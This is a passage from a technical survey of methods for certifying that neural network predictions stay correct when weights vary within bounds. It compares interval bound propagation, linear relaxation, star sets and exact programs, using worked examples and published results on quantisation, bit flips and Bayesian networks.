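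With one hidden layer, this kind of linear relaxation can therefore match IBP's bounds but never give tighter ones. The loss per neuron is largest when the pre-activation interval is centred on zero. For a pre-activation in [−1, 1], the lower line gives a lower bound of −0.5, while IBP gives 0.

A different lower line avoids the problem. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. If the later weights are exact and IBP supplies the pre-activation intervals, flat lower lines (slope 0) never make the result looser than IBP, because each line stays within the neuron's IBP activation interval and adding coefficients before computing bounds never widens the bounds. However, a flat line discards the neuron's dependence on earlier layers, so a steeper line can be better in deeper networks. Computing both ranges and keeping their overlap is always safe.

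Interval coefficients can give looser bounds than IBP even when no ReLU switches between active and inactive. In a mirror image of the worked example, the input x = 1 feeds neurons p and q through weights of 1, and these feed a neuron r through weights of 1 and −1, with a fixed bias of 1. The output is r times a weight t = 1. Each of the five weights may change by up to 0.1.

IBP gives r in [0.6, 1.4] and an output in [0.54, 1.54], which is exact because each weight affects the result along only one path. Backward substitution multiplies t into the coefficients of p and q and into the constant, then lets these three copies vary independently, which widens the range to [0.298, 1.702]. In deep networks, IBP loses dependence on early weights that reach the output along several paths, and interval coefficients lose dependence on late weights that several paths enter.

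In published work with interval weights, neither method is better in general, either. *Abstract Gradient Training*, by Sosnin and colleagues, bounds both a network's outputs and the gradients that training computes from them. Its tightest results used IBP for the gradients and either IBP or CROWN for the outputs. Using linear bounds for the gradients as well gave looser results, partly because linear bounds on the softmax function, which turns outputs into probabilities, can be orders of magnitude looser than the constant bounds 0 and 1.

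### Choosing weight endpoints by sign

For fully connected ReLU networks, a short derivation shows how backward substitution can avoid interval coefficients. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's encoding, described earlier, bounds every later pre-activation by two sums that are linear in the activations:

(w − ε) · a + b − ε_b ≤ z ≤ (w + ε) · a + b + ε_b,

where w is the neuron's row of weights and ε is subtracted from or added to every entry. When a lower bound needs a replacement for z, it can use the left side if z has a positive coefficient and the right side if the coefficient is negative. All coefficients remain ordinary numbers, so the cost is about the same as with exact weights.

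In the worked example, the margin is at least 0.9p − 1.1q + 0.5. Substituting again gives 0.81a − 1.21a + 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.4a. Since a is at most 1.1, the margin is at least 0.06, which is its true minimum. In the mirror image, the same rule gives the exact range, [0.54, 1.54].

The rule is exact at any depth if no ReLU switches on or off anywhere in the weight box. When activations are non-negative, the sign of a neuron's coefficient alone determines the worst endpoint of each of its weights. These endpoints, with the matching choices in the first layer, therefore define a single network in the box that reaches the bound.

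In fully connected networks, the exact problem is therefore hard because ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, not because unknown weights are multiplied together. Convolutional layers add another source of error, because the bound may use the same weight's lower endpoint at one position and its upper endpoint at another.

### Star sets

Zubair and colleagues track the effect of each weight change on all neurons together. Their method, ModelStar, describes the possible values of a layer by a star set, which contains all vectors of the form

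x = v₀ + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_m v_m

whose variables α₁, …, α_m satisfy a list of linear constraints. The vector v₀ is the centre. Each variable αⱼ and its vector vⱼ form a generator, and vⱼ records how one disturbance shifts every neuron in the layer.

For example, the earlier convolutional filter with one weight between 0.9 and 1.1 produced two equal activations, h₁ and h₂. Their star set has centre (1, 1) and one generator, (1, 1), whose coefficient lies between −0.1 and 0.1. In the margin h₁ − h₂ + 0.1, the generator contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so the margin is exactly 0.1, whereas IBP gave the interval [−0.1, 0.3].

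Zubair and colleagues prove that when the first uncertain layer has m independent disturbances, a star set with m generators describes its pre-activations exactly. In a fully connected layer where each weight varies separately, one generator per neuron is enough. The first layer of one of their digit classifiers has 802,816 weights but needs only 1,024 generators.

Later layers with exact weights multiply the centre and each generator by their weight matrices. For a ReLU that may switch, a star set can represent the output by a new variable h with three linear constraints: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L). These enclose the ReLU in a triangle, which lies within both Weng and colleagues' two lines and the IBP interval. The star set's output range is therefore never wider than either method's if only one layer varies and all methods use the same pre-activation intervals. An exact mode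 instead splits the set whenever a ReLU may switch, but each such neuron can double the number of pieces.

At a second uncertain layer, the weight changes multiply the incoming generators, which again creates products of unknowns. ModelStar replaces these products with one interval per neuron. If the incoming star set has m generators and the layer has n neurons and q independent disturbances, the new set has m + n + q generators. Keeping the products would add mq generators instead of the n used for the intervals.

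The worked example shows how little this approximation can loosen the bounds. There, a = 1 + α and p = (1 + β)(1 + α) = 1 + α + β + αβ, where α and β are at most 0.1 in size. The star set keeps α and β and replaces αβ with a separate variable of at most 0.01 in size. When q is subtracted from p, α cancels, and the difference lies within ±(0.2 + 0.02). Changes to the output weights add 0.2, and their products with the earlier variables add at most 0.042. The total is 0.462, so the margin is at least 0.038. This certifies the prediction at ε = 0.1, where IBP fails. The same calculation gives a certified radius of about 0.107, or 95% of the true tolerance.

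| Method | Worked example | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.06, 0.94] | [0.54, 1.54] |
| IBP with endpoint products | [−0.102, 1.102] | [0.54, 1.54] |
| Interval coefficients | [0.06, 0.94] | [0.298, 1.702] |
| Endpoints chosen by sign | [0.06, 0.94] | [0.54, 1.54] |
| Star sets | [0.038, 0.962] | [0.438, 1.562] |

The table gives ranges calculated for these two small networks, in which no ReLU switches between active and inactive. The mirror image shows that star sets can also give looser bounds than IBP when several layers vary.

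Star sets take a lot of computation because bounding each neuron before a ReLU requires solving linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. The number of programs grows with the number of neurons, and their size grows with the number of generators. Zubair and colleagues tested the fully connected layers of VGG19, a large image classifier. When all 103 million weights of the first such layer varied by 1% of their range, each image took an average of 120 minutes on a 64-core computer. They did not test VGG19's convolutional layers, whose many neurons would have required still more time and memory.

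### Exact formulations with products

Optimisation software can also treat the weights as variables and keep every product. Sosnin and colleagues describe each ReLU with a yes-or-no variable s and a constant M larger than any possible pre-activation:

h ≥ z, h ≤ z + M(1 − s), 0 ≤ h ≤ Ms.

If s = 1, these constraints force h = z, and if s = 0, they force h = 0. (The published version has −Ms instead of M(1 − s) in the second constraint. This must be a misprint, since with s = 1 the constraints would require h to be both at least z and at most z − M.) Because z contains products of weights and activations, the result is a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints. It represents the network exactly, but solving it can take a very long time.

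McCormick envelopes replace each product with linear constraints. If a weight w lies in [w_L, w_U] and an activation a lies in [l, u], their product y satisfies

- y ≥ w_L a + lw − w_L l
- y ≥ w_U a + uw − w_U u
- y ≤ w_L a + uw − w_L u
- y ≤ w_U a + lw − w_U l.

Each constraint comes from multiplying two nonnegative quantities. For instance, the first is (w − w_L)(a − l) ≥ 0 rearranged. When w is at either end of its interval, the only value the constraints allow is the true product.

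For a fully connected ReLU network and a single input, the envelopes do not loosen the bounds. For given activations, a neuron's pre-activation z is lowest and highest when each weight is at an endpoint of its interval, where the constraints are exact. The envelopes therefore give the same two linear limits on z as Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's encoding, which needs no products.

The products of weights and activations matter again when one weight appears in several places. This happens in convolutional layers, and also when one program covers several inputs, because every input passes through the same weights. Such a program can bound accuracy on a whole data set more tightly than separate certificates can. But relaxing the products then requires a new variable for each product and each input, so the linear program can be much larger than the quadratic one.

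One experiment by Sosnin and colleagues separates the two relaxations. They bounded the ten parameters of a linear classifier after 14 training batches, allowing for one wrong label. The total width of the parameter intervals and the computation time were:

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact products and yes-or-no variables | 15.3 | 3,240 s |
| Relaxed products only | 16.6 | 9,020 s |
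| Relaxed yes-or-no variables only | 201.9 | 33,157 s |
| Both relaxed (linear program) | 207.7 | 157 s |
| IBP | 339.7 | 2.2 s |

Relaxing the products reduced precision only slightly, but relaxing the yes-or-no variables made the result about 13 times wider. The classifier had no hidden layer, so the yes-or-no variables described the wrong label and the loss function instead of hidden ReLUs. The experiment therefore gives only indirect evidence about output bounds for deep networks.

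### Splitting the weight box

Splitting the weight box into smaller boxes can tighten the bounds from any of these methods. The whole box is certified if every smaller box is certified.

In the worked example with ε = 0.1, IBP succeeds if the interval for the weight into a is split into three equal parts. For a part that ends at a_max and has width d, the lower bound on the margin is

0.5 − 0.4a_max − 0.81d.

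The part ending at 1.1 has the lowest bound, 0.06 − 0.81d. Two parts are too few, because d = 0.1 gives a bound of −0.021. With three parts, d is about 0.067 and the bound is 0.006. As the parts become narrower, the bound approaches the true minimum of 0.06.

Splitting every weight's interval is impossible in a realistic network, because halving the intervals of k weights creates 2ᵏ boxes. But a first-layer neuron's weights affect the output only through its pre-activation, so splitting the pre-activation's interval can replace splitting the intervals of all those weights. A split at zero also determines whether the ReLU is active or inactive in each half. Mixed-integer programming solvers use such splits, choosing their order and discarding cases that the solvers' bounds rule out. The number of cases can still double with each ReLU that could be either active or inactive.

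For Bayesian networks, Wicker and colleagues sample weights, build boxes around them, and bound the outputs over each box. The boxes need not cover the whole weight space. If they do not overlap, the total probability of the certified boxes is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds. A box that fails certification reduces this total only by its own probability. Wicker and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks with 471,000 parameters.

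### Bounds from norms

Tsai and colleagues (2021) took a different approach, bounding the change in the margin with a single formula. According to Zubair and colleagues, this bound covers activation functions that never decrease, are never negative and never change faster than their inputs. ReLU meets all three conditions.

A simple bound of this general kind follows from the sizes of the weights. Suppose that only layer N varies, by up to ε, and that a is the vector of activations entering it. Each pre-activation then changes by at most ε‖a‖₁, and a ReLU cannot enlarge a change. Each later hidden layer multiplies the largest change by at most its largest row sum, which is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one of its neurons. If N is a hidden layer, the margin therefore changes by at most

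ε‖a‖₁ × (row sums of the later hidden layers, multiplied together) × ‖w_c − w_r‖₁,

where w_c and w_r are the output weights of the correct and the rival class.

This simple bound is never tighter than IBP applied to the same difference of output rows, because IBP computes a separate interval for each neuron, while the simple bound assumes that every neuron in a layer changes by the largest possible amount. But the simple bound depends on the weights in a simple way, so it is easy to use as a penalty during training. Tsai and colleagues also proposed training losses to make networks more robust to weight changes.

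### Cost and scale

For a network with K layers of n neurons, CROWN's computation grows as K²n³, because CROWN substitutes backwards from every neuron in every layer. IBP's grows as Kn². Ignoring constant factors, CROWN needs about Kn times as much computation as IBP, or 1,280 times as much for five layers of 256 neurons. Sosnin and colleagues estimate that interval weights quadruple CROWN's computation.

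Using IBP to compute all the intermediate intervals avoids much of this computation. It leaves only one backward substitution per margin, each taking about Kn² multiplications, but it makes the linear bounds on the ReLUs looser.

| Method | What it keeps | What it relaxes | Computation | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation (Weng and colleagues) | Cancellation between paths after one uncertain layer | ReLUs that may switch; all relations from a second uncertain layer on | Up to about K²n³ | Fully connected layers of VGG19, in Zubair and colleagues' tests |
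| Interval CROWN (Sosnin and colleagues) | Cancellation between paths in all layers | ReLUs that may switch; repeated late weights | About four times CROWN's | Dense layers of a steering network, for interval methods in general |
| ModelStar (Zubair and colleagues) | Exact effects of the first uncertain layer | ReLUs that may switch; products in later uncertain layers | Linear programs for each neuron | Fully connected layers of VGG19 |
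| Mixed-integer program with products (Sosnin and colleagues) | All relations | Nothing | Can grow exponentially | Linear classifier with ten parameters |
| Many small boxes (Wicker and colleagues) | Differences between boxes | Relations within each box | One calculation per box | Convolutional network with 471,000 parameters |
| Margin bound (Tsai and colleagues) | Overall size of the change | Differences between neurons | One formula per margin | Fully connected layers of VGG19, in Zubair and colleagues' tests |

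## Measured gaps between certified and true tolerance

In small examples, algebra gives the true tolerance, so it is easy to calculate what share of it a method certifies. For trained networks, researchers rarely know the true tolerance. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a weight box contains two networks that classify the same input differently. Their proof gives every weight the same radius, so the problem is hard even for the simplest kind of box.

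The problem can be hard even without ReLUs. Wurm considered networks whose neurons output their weighted sums unchanged. If several connections share a weight, deciding whether some network in the box satisfies a list of equations on its outputs is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

Published experiments compare certified tolerances with quantities that are easier to obtain than the true tolerance, such as the size of a successful attack or the results of a tighter method.

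### Limits from above and below

A successful attack changes the trained weights so that the network makes a mistake. If no weight changes by more than 0.125, the true tolerance is at most 0.125. The true tolerance therefore lies between the certified radius and the largest change that a successful attack makes to any one weight.

In the worked example with neurons a, p and q, lowering both weights after a on the path through p by ε and raising the corresponding weights on the path through q by ε reduces the margin to 0.5 − 4ε. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.125, so the true tolerance is at most 0.125. IBP with endpoint products certifies a radius of 0.083, which is therefore at least two thirds of the true tolerance, whatever its exact value.

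Star sets give a tighter certificate than IBP and certify the same prediction up to a radius of about 0.107. The true tolerance is therefore at least that large, so IBP certifies at most 78% of it, and the actual share is 74%.

The ratio of attack size to certified radius depends as much on the quality of the attack as on the quality of the certificate. A crude attack can be many times larger than necessary, which makes the ratio large even if the certificate is exact. The ratio is therefore only an upper limit on the factor by which a method underestimates the true tolerance.

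Many experiments fix a radius and count the images that each method certifies. If one sound method certifies 150 images and another certifies only 50 of them, the weaker method failed to certify at least 100 images that no network in the box misclassifies. The counts do not measure how far apart the two methods' certified radii are.

### Worst-case and random changes

Researchers also test networks by changing the weights at random. A certificate has to cover the worst case, and random changes rarely come near it, as the earlier example of a neuron with 10,000 inputs showed.

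A typical MNIST digit has an l1 norm ‖x‖₁ of about 100 and a Euclidean norm ‖x‖₂ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) of about 9. With a weight radius of 0.001, the largest possible shift of a first-layer pre-activation is

ε‖x‖₁ = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

If each weight instead changes independently and uniformly by between −0.001 and 0.001, the shift has a standard deviation of

ε‖x‖₂/√3 = 0.001 × 9/1.73 ≈ 0.005.

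The worst shift is about 19 times the typical one. Raising every weight of the neuron by 0.001 produces this worst shift of exactly 0.1, so the interval is as narrow as a sound interval can be. Random tests would make the interval look far too wide, because even half the worst shift is more than nine standard deviations from zero.

The ratio of the worst shift to the standard deviation is √3‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂. For n equal inputs it is √(3n), so random tests are less informative about the worst case in wider layers.

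Random tests provide statistical evidence. If 1,000 networks drawn at random from the box all predict correctly, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the networks in the box make a mistake. In the worked example, a radius of 0.2 is almost twice the true tolerance, but by a rough estimate only 1% to 2% of random draws at that radius give a wrong prediction. Marzari and colleagues show that exact answers are hard to compute, then use sampling to estimate how far the weights can move and attach a probability to the result.

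*When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares worst-case and average error for whole networks on chips that store weights in memory devices and compute directly in that memory. Such a chip can check each weight as it writes it and correct the stored value until the error is below a set limit, which puts the weights in a box. A search for the worst combination of weight errors within these limits drove the network's error rate close to 100% on representative networks and data sets. Averages from 100,000 random simulations looked stable but greatly underestimated these failures.

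The result also limits how many images any sound method can certify. If one network in the box misclassifies nearly every image, even the most precise sound method can certify at most a few at that radius, so a low count would be correct.

Qin and colleagues also argue against designing hardware around the worst case, because the worst combinations may be exceedingly rare. They recommend a percentile instead, such as the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of random variations reach. This is a sensible measure for independent device errors, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who can choose the combination.

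### Certified radii and attack sizes

Weng and colleagues compared certified radii with the sizes of fault sneaking attacks on ten-layer fully connected networks. They considered changes to each of the last four layers separately, on four image data sets, including Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). The attacks lowered overall accuracy by 2 to 6.5 percentage points.

The first three columns of numbers are for MNIST. The rest give the ratio of attack size to certified radius on the other data sets, calculated from the published figures.

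| Layer | Certified radius | Attack size | Ratio | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 21,000 | 12,500 | 5,750 | 9,000 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 1,850 | 1,280 | 480 | 800 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 170 | 110 | 45 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

These certificates come from linear relaxation, not IBP, because only one layer varies. The last row shows that much of the difference comes from the attack, so the ratios do not by themselves show that the bounds are very loose.

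For layer 10, the certificate is exact. The activations entering the output layer are constants, so changing its weights by up to ε can lower the correct output by ε‖a‖₁ and raise a rival output by the same amount, where a is the vector of those activations. The two outputs have separate weights, so both changes can happen in the same network. The true tolerance is therefore

margin/(2‖a‖₁)

for the rival with the smallest margin, and this is also the certified radius. The ratio of 9 on MNIST reflects only the attack. The attacker also wants to keep most other predictions the same, which takes larger changes than altering one prediction in the easiest way.

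A short derivation suggests that the attack also explains most of the ratio for layer 9. Suppose that no ReLU switches between active and inactive at these small radii, and let w_c and w_r be the output weights of the correct and the rival class for the active neurons. If a now stands for the activations entering layer 9, the two quantities are

- margin/(‖a‖₁(‖w_c‖₁ + ‖w_r‖₁)) for the certified radius, because Weng and colleagues bound the two outputs separately
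- margin/(‖a‖₁‖w_c − w_r‖₁) for the true tolerance.

For two unrelated rows of normally distributed weights, the true tolerance is about √2 (1.4) times the certified radius. Trained rows may give a different factor, but the factor could approach 170 only if the two rows were almost identical. IBP with the tighter margin test would give the exact tolerance for this layer, because only the last two layers of weights matter.

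The figures for layers 7 and 8 are harder to interpret. The certified radius falls by a factor of about 12 to 14 on every data set from layer 9 to layer 8, and again from layer 8 to layer 7, while the attack size falls by only 8% to 29% per layer. Weng and colleagues give two explanations: that the linear bounds become looser as they pass through more layers, and that earlier layers are more vulnerable to the attack.

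The attack sizes support only a small difference in vulnerability between layers, although they are a poor guide to the smallest harmful change. The steps in the certified radius from layer to layer resemble the ninefold growth per layer estimated earlier for interval bounds. This is unexpected, because linear relaxation keeps the cancellation between paths that IBP loses. Either enough ReLUs can switch to spoil that cancellation, or the earlier layers' true tolerance is much smaller. An attack that searches for the smallest change that alters one prediction could help decide which.

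The certified radii for layer 7 also have only one significant digit. A published value of 0.000002 could stand for anything from 0.0000015 to 0.0000025, so the ratio of 21,000 could be anywhere from about 17,000 to 28,000.

### How many images different methods certify

Zubair and colleagues compared their star-set method, ModelStar, with Weng and colleagues' method, which they reimplemented from the published algorithm because the code was missing from the repository named in the paper. They also tested the margin bound by Tsai and colleagues.

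Each radius is a percentage of the layer's weight range, the difference between its largest and smallest weights. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, a radius of 0.03% is 0.0003. For comparison, rounding weights to 256 evenly spaced values across the range changes each weight by up to about 0.2% of the range.

The main test used a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 neurons and an accuracy of 99.72%. Zubair and colleagues chose 200 images that the trained network classified correctly, 20 for each digit. They also tested 20 images on VGG19.

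| Layers whose weights vary | Radius | ModelStar | Weng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, layer 1 | 0.03% | 189 of 200 | 52 of 200 |
| Digit classifier, layers 3 and 4 | Some of the tested radii | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| VGG19, first fully connected layer | 0.01% | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

In the first row, at least 137 images that linear relaxation could not certify have a true tolerance above the tested radius. The 11 images that ModelStar did not certify may have a smaller true tolerance, or the star sets may be too loose to certify them.

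When a single layer of the digit classifier varied, ModelStar certified at least as many images as both other methods in every test. When two layers varied, it certified at least as many as Weng and colleagues' method. Tsai and colleagues give no way to compute output bounds for that case, so their method was not compared.

Layers 4 and 5 of the digit classifier each have 65,536 weights, but ModelStar certified fewer images for changes to layer 4 than for equal percentage changes to layer 5. Zubair and colleagues attribute this to having to approximate one more layer of ReLUs. The network may also tolerate less change to layer 4. In an experiment they cite, by Cheney and colleagues (2017), random changes to earlier layers of a convolutional network reduced accuracy more than changes to later ones.

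The extra certificates usually take more time, but not always. On the digit classifier, ModelStar was about as fast as linear relaxation, or faster, for changes to the early layers, and slower for changes to the later ones. For later layers, a larger radius can shorten the calculation, because the program stops as soon as it fails to rule out a rival class.

On VGG19, ModelStar took about twice as long as linear relaxation in some cases, but its run time rose steeply with the radius. The two-hour average mentioned earlier was for a radius 100 times the one in the table. The VGG19 test covers only 20 images because of these long run times. With so few images, a difference of seven is only a rough measure of how the methods differ.

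Zubair and colleagues also checked six safety properties on one of the 45 networks in the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each property normally covers a range of inputs, but they fixed the input at the midpoint of that range. ModelStar generally certified larger weight changes than linear relaxation but took longer.

There was no other method to compare with for convolutional layers, so the certified radii given earlier for the convolutional digit classifier have no second measurement to compare against. There is also no second measurement for a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components from vibration and flight data. Zubair and colleagues tested this network on six properties, such as that a worse sensor reading never leads to a longer predicted life. As the radius grew, the properties could no longer be certified, but the experiment does not show whether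 any networks in the box violated them.

Zubair and colleagues expect a noticeable gap between ModelStar's certified radii and the random weight changes that networks tolerate. They expect a smaller gap between the certified radii and the true worst case, but write that measuring it needs further research.

### Tests of interval bounds alone

Most of the results above concern linear relaxation, because only one layer varies. In the experiment with layers 3 and 4, the two varying layers are adjacent, so Weng and colleagues' method reduces to pure IBP. The result of 200 images against none is therefore direct evidence that IBP can fail on every image in a test set even when all the predictions are safe.

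The version of IBP in this experiment uses midpoint-radius products and bounds the two outputs separately. Using endpoint products and subtracting the output rows before bounding would give tighter bounds on the margin, but the experiment does not show how many more images this would certify.

The reimplementation is another possible source of error, but copying the misprint described earlier would not explain the result, because it would raise the lower bounds and produce more certificates instead of fewer.

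Zubair and colleagues also varied layers 4 and 5 together, which again tests pure IBP, and layers 3 and 5 together, which leaves one linear step in between. ModelStar certified at least as many images in all these tests, and its advantage was clearest when earlier layers varied. For one image of a zero, they also compared the output ranges when layers 3 and 4 varied by 0.01% of layer 3's weight range. ModelStar's ranges were narrow enough to certify the prediction, but the IBP ranges were too wide.

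Sosnin and colleagues compared IBP with interval CROWN in their work on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters part of the training data. They trained networks to predict household electricity use and calculated an interval for each weight that contains every value the attacker could make it take. Each training step requires bounds on the network's outputs, which they computed with either IBP or CROWN. They compared the average width of the weight intervals at the end of training.

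CROWN gave narrower weight intervals for deeper networks, but IBP could give narrower ones for shallow, wide networks. This is consistent with the two small examples above, in which the better order of multiplication depended on whether paths split or merged. Sosnin and colleagues computed both sets of bounds at every step in their other experiments and kept the tighter value for each element.

The comparison shows which method is tighter but not how close either is to the true value. Differences also build up during training, because the weight intervals from one step enter the bounds for the next. A difference in final width may therefore come from much smaller differences in the output bounds at each step.

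An exact method can show which verification failures come from loose bounds. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* follows its bound-based stage with mixed-integer programming, which can settle cases that the bounds leave open. The tests covered networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, weights stored in four to eight bits, and attacks that flip one to four bits. The exact stage proved safety in many tasks where the bounds alone were too loose to do so. However, these attacks change a few weights by large amounts, so the result does not apply to boxes in which every weight moves slightly.

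### Comparisons that are still missing

No published experiment appears to compare IBP's certified radius with the true tolerance of a trained network when the weights of all layers vary. Weng and colleagues' table covers one layer at a time, and the ModelStar experiments cover at most two. The only figure for a whole network is the rough estimate given earlier, that interval bounds were about 200 times too wide for five layers with random weights.

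Attacks that minimize the largest weight change would give a better upper limit. Related tools already exist. In *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), Tsai and colleagues tested trained networks with projected gradient descent on the weights, and Qin and colleagues describe a search for the most harmful errors within fixed limits. Running such an attack on the same images and weight box as IBP would give an upper bound on the gap.

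*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* gives formulas for weight changes that alter a prediction, and describes the smallest such change in terms of a constant that limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights. It contrasts this approach with certified regions, but comparing the two on trained networks would still require calculating both for the same predictions.

An exact comparison of certified and true tolerance should be possible for small fully connected networks. Repeatedly halving the radius with Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's exact encoding would find the true tolerance for one image. Their solver did not finish on the full collision-avoidance network, so the study would probably have to start with smaller networks. It could also test the endpoint product and the tighter margin test separately, which no published comparison does.

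## Certificates for quantised, Bayesian and retrained networks

Most of the experiments so far searched for the largest radius that a method could certify. In many applications, the radius is instead set by the number of bits per weight, the spread of a Bayesian posterior, or the amount of training data that may be wrong. Certification then succeeds only if the bounds are tight enough at that radius.

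### From bit width to radius

Rounding a weight to the nearest of several evenly spaced values changes it by at most half the spacing. Weng and colleagues use a list that runs from −2^(d−2)q to 2^(d−2)q in steps of q, where d is the number of bits per weight. If the list just reaches the layer's largest absolute weight, w_max, then q = w_max/2^(d−2), and the radius is

ε = q/2 = w_max/2^(d−1).

For w_max = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.0625 at four bits, 0.0156 at six bits and 0.0039 at eight bits. Each extra bit halves the radius. Some quantisation methods choose for each weight whether to round up or down, which doubles the radius to q.

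The same formula converts a certified radius into a bit width. The table uses the certified radii given earlier for Weng and colleagues' ten-layer digit classifier. The bit widths are rough estimates because they depend on the assumption that the largest weight in every layer is 0.5.

| Layer with rounded weights | Certified radius | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0083 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 12 |
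| 8 | 0.000026 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 19 |

Each row assumes that all other layers keep their exact weights. Rounding every layer at once would require still more bits.

Quantised networks often work well with eight bits or fewer. The certificates need more bits partly because they cover the worst-case rounding errors, whereas real rounding errors mostly cancel each other out.

Loose bounds increase the number of bits per weight that a certificate needs. By the rough estimate given earlier, for five layers with random weights, interval bounds are about 200 times too wide, so the certified radius is about 200 times smaller than the true tolerance. Since log₂ 200 is about 7.6, an IBP certificate needs about eight more bits per weight than the true tolerance requires. If a network could tolerate every possible eight-bit rounding, IBP would certify it only at about 16 bits.

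A weight box is most useful before anyone has chosen the rounded weights, or when different devices may round them differently. Once the rounded weights are known, running the quantised network on an input gives its prediction without any need for bounds.

Many chips also round the activations, and a weight box does not cover this rounding. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so IBP can handle it like a ReLU, by applying it to both ends of each activation interval.

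### Certified radii as a training aid

Weng and colleagues used certified radii to find better quantised networks. Their method minimises the training loss over the spacing q and the rounded weights, while keeping every rounded weight within a threshold of its original value. They set each layer's threshold to a percentile, usually the median, of the certified radii computed for 100 training images.

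They solved this optimisation problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits it into simpler steps. One step adjusts a copy of the weights to reduce the loss while staying within the thresholds. Another adjusts the spacing, and a third rounds a second copy to whole multiples of that spacing. A penalty pulls the two copies together.

The tests covered fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and 4, 6 or 8 bits per weight. On SVHN, the thresholds raised the test accuracy of an eight-layer network by about 10 percentage points, bringing it close to its accuracy without quantisation. They also raised the training accuracy. The method finds only local solutions, and the thresholds apparently led it to better ones, since an extra constraint cannot improve the best possible training loss.

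The exact threshold had little effect on accuracy unless it was very large. For a six-layer network with six bits, accuracy was 83.4% with the smallest of the 100 certified radii as the threshold and 83.0% with the largest. At two, five and ten times the largest radius, it fell to 82.7%, 78.6% and 76.1%. These figures suggest that the thresholds help mainly by keeping the rounded weights close to the trained ones.

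The result does not certify the quantised network, even on the 100 images, because the threshold is the median certified radius and about half of the images have radii below it. The theorem used to compute the radii also allows only one layer to change, but quantisation changes every layer.

In early layers, the rounded weights may be unable to meet the thresholds. For example, the threshold for layer 7 of the ten-layer SVHN network is its certified radius, 0.000004. If an eight-bit list has a largest value of 0.5, its values are about 0.0078 apart, so only about 0.1% of the range lies within the threshold of a listed value. By this rough estimate, about 999 in 1,000 weights would have to move further than the threshold allows. ADMM can bring its two copies of such a layer closer together, but it cannot make them equal.

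### Flipped bits

A bit flip can change a stored weight much more than rounding does. In eight-bit two's complement, flipping the sign bit changes the stored integer by 128, while rounding to the nearest integer shifts the scaled weight by at most 0.5. A box that covers any single flip would therefore need a radius at least 256 times the rounding radius. It would also let every weight change by that much, although a single flip changes only one.

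For a fixed input, it may be simpler to test every bit flip. A layer with 65,536 eight-bit weights has 524,288 bits, so testing each single flip takes 524,288 ordinary runs of the network and gives an exact answer. Two flips give about 137 billion combinations, and if the input varies, simple enumeration is not possible even for one flip.

The bit-flip verification method described earlier avoids such a wide box by using two intervals for each attacked weight, but many proofs of safety still needed its exact stage.

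### Weight boxes in Bayesian networks

The weight distribution of a trained Bayesian network, called the posterior, is usually too hard to compute exactly, so many methods approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

Wicker and colleagues (2020) bound the probability that a network drawn from this distribution gives a safe output for every input in a given set. They build boxes around random draws and use IBP or linear relaxation to try to prove that every network in a box is safe on the whole set. They then add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes for which the proof succeeds.

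If the weights are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each weight lies in its interval. For a weight with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of lying between l and u is

Φ((u − μ)/σ) − Φ((l − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Adding the probabilities of overlapping boxes would count the shared region twice. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues corrected for this with the Bonferroni inequalities. The simplest one adds the probabilities of all the boxes and subtracts the probability of each pairwise overlap, which gives a lower bound on the probability of the combined region. Each overlap is itself a box, so the product formula also gives its probability.

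The 2023 version also computes upper bounds. It attacks a sampled network to search the input set for an input that produces an unsafe output. If the output bounds for that input are unsafe across the whole box, the method subtracts the box's probability from 1.

A second calculation bounds the average prediction, which determines the network's final decision. It multiplies the worst output in each box by the box's probability and assumes the worst possible output everywhere else. For example, if the boxes together have a probability of 0.9 and the correct class gets a probability of at least 0.8 throughout them, the average probability for the correct class is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

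### Large boxes and provability

A larger box contains more of the posterior, but its output bounds are wider, so it is less likely to pass the safety check. The earlier worked example with neurons a, p and q shows how severe this trade-off can be. Suppose its five weights are independent and normally distributed, each with its trained value as the mean and a standard deviation of 0.05.

IBP certifies a box of radius 0.083 around the trained weights, which contains about 60% of the posterior. An exact method could certify a radius of 0.112, which would raise this to about 88%. The difference is due to IBP's loose bounds. By a rough estimate, fewer than one in 100,000 networks drawn from the posterior gives a wrong prediction, so nearly all of the remaining 12% are also safe. They are left out because the certificate uses a single box around the trained weights, and additional boxes could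 cover some of them.

Covering the posterior with boxes gets much harder as the number of weights grows. The values in the table come from the product formula for a box centred on the mean.

| Number of weights | Probability of a box of ±2.5 standard deviations | Half-width needed for a probability of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 2.3 standard deviations |
| 100 | 29% | 3.3 standard deviations |
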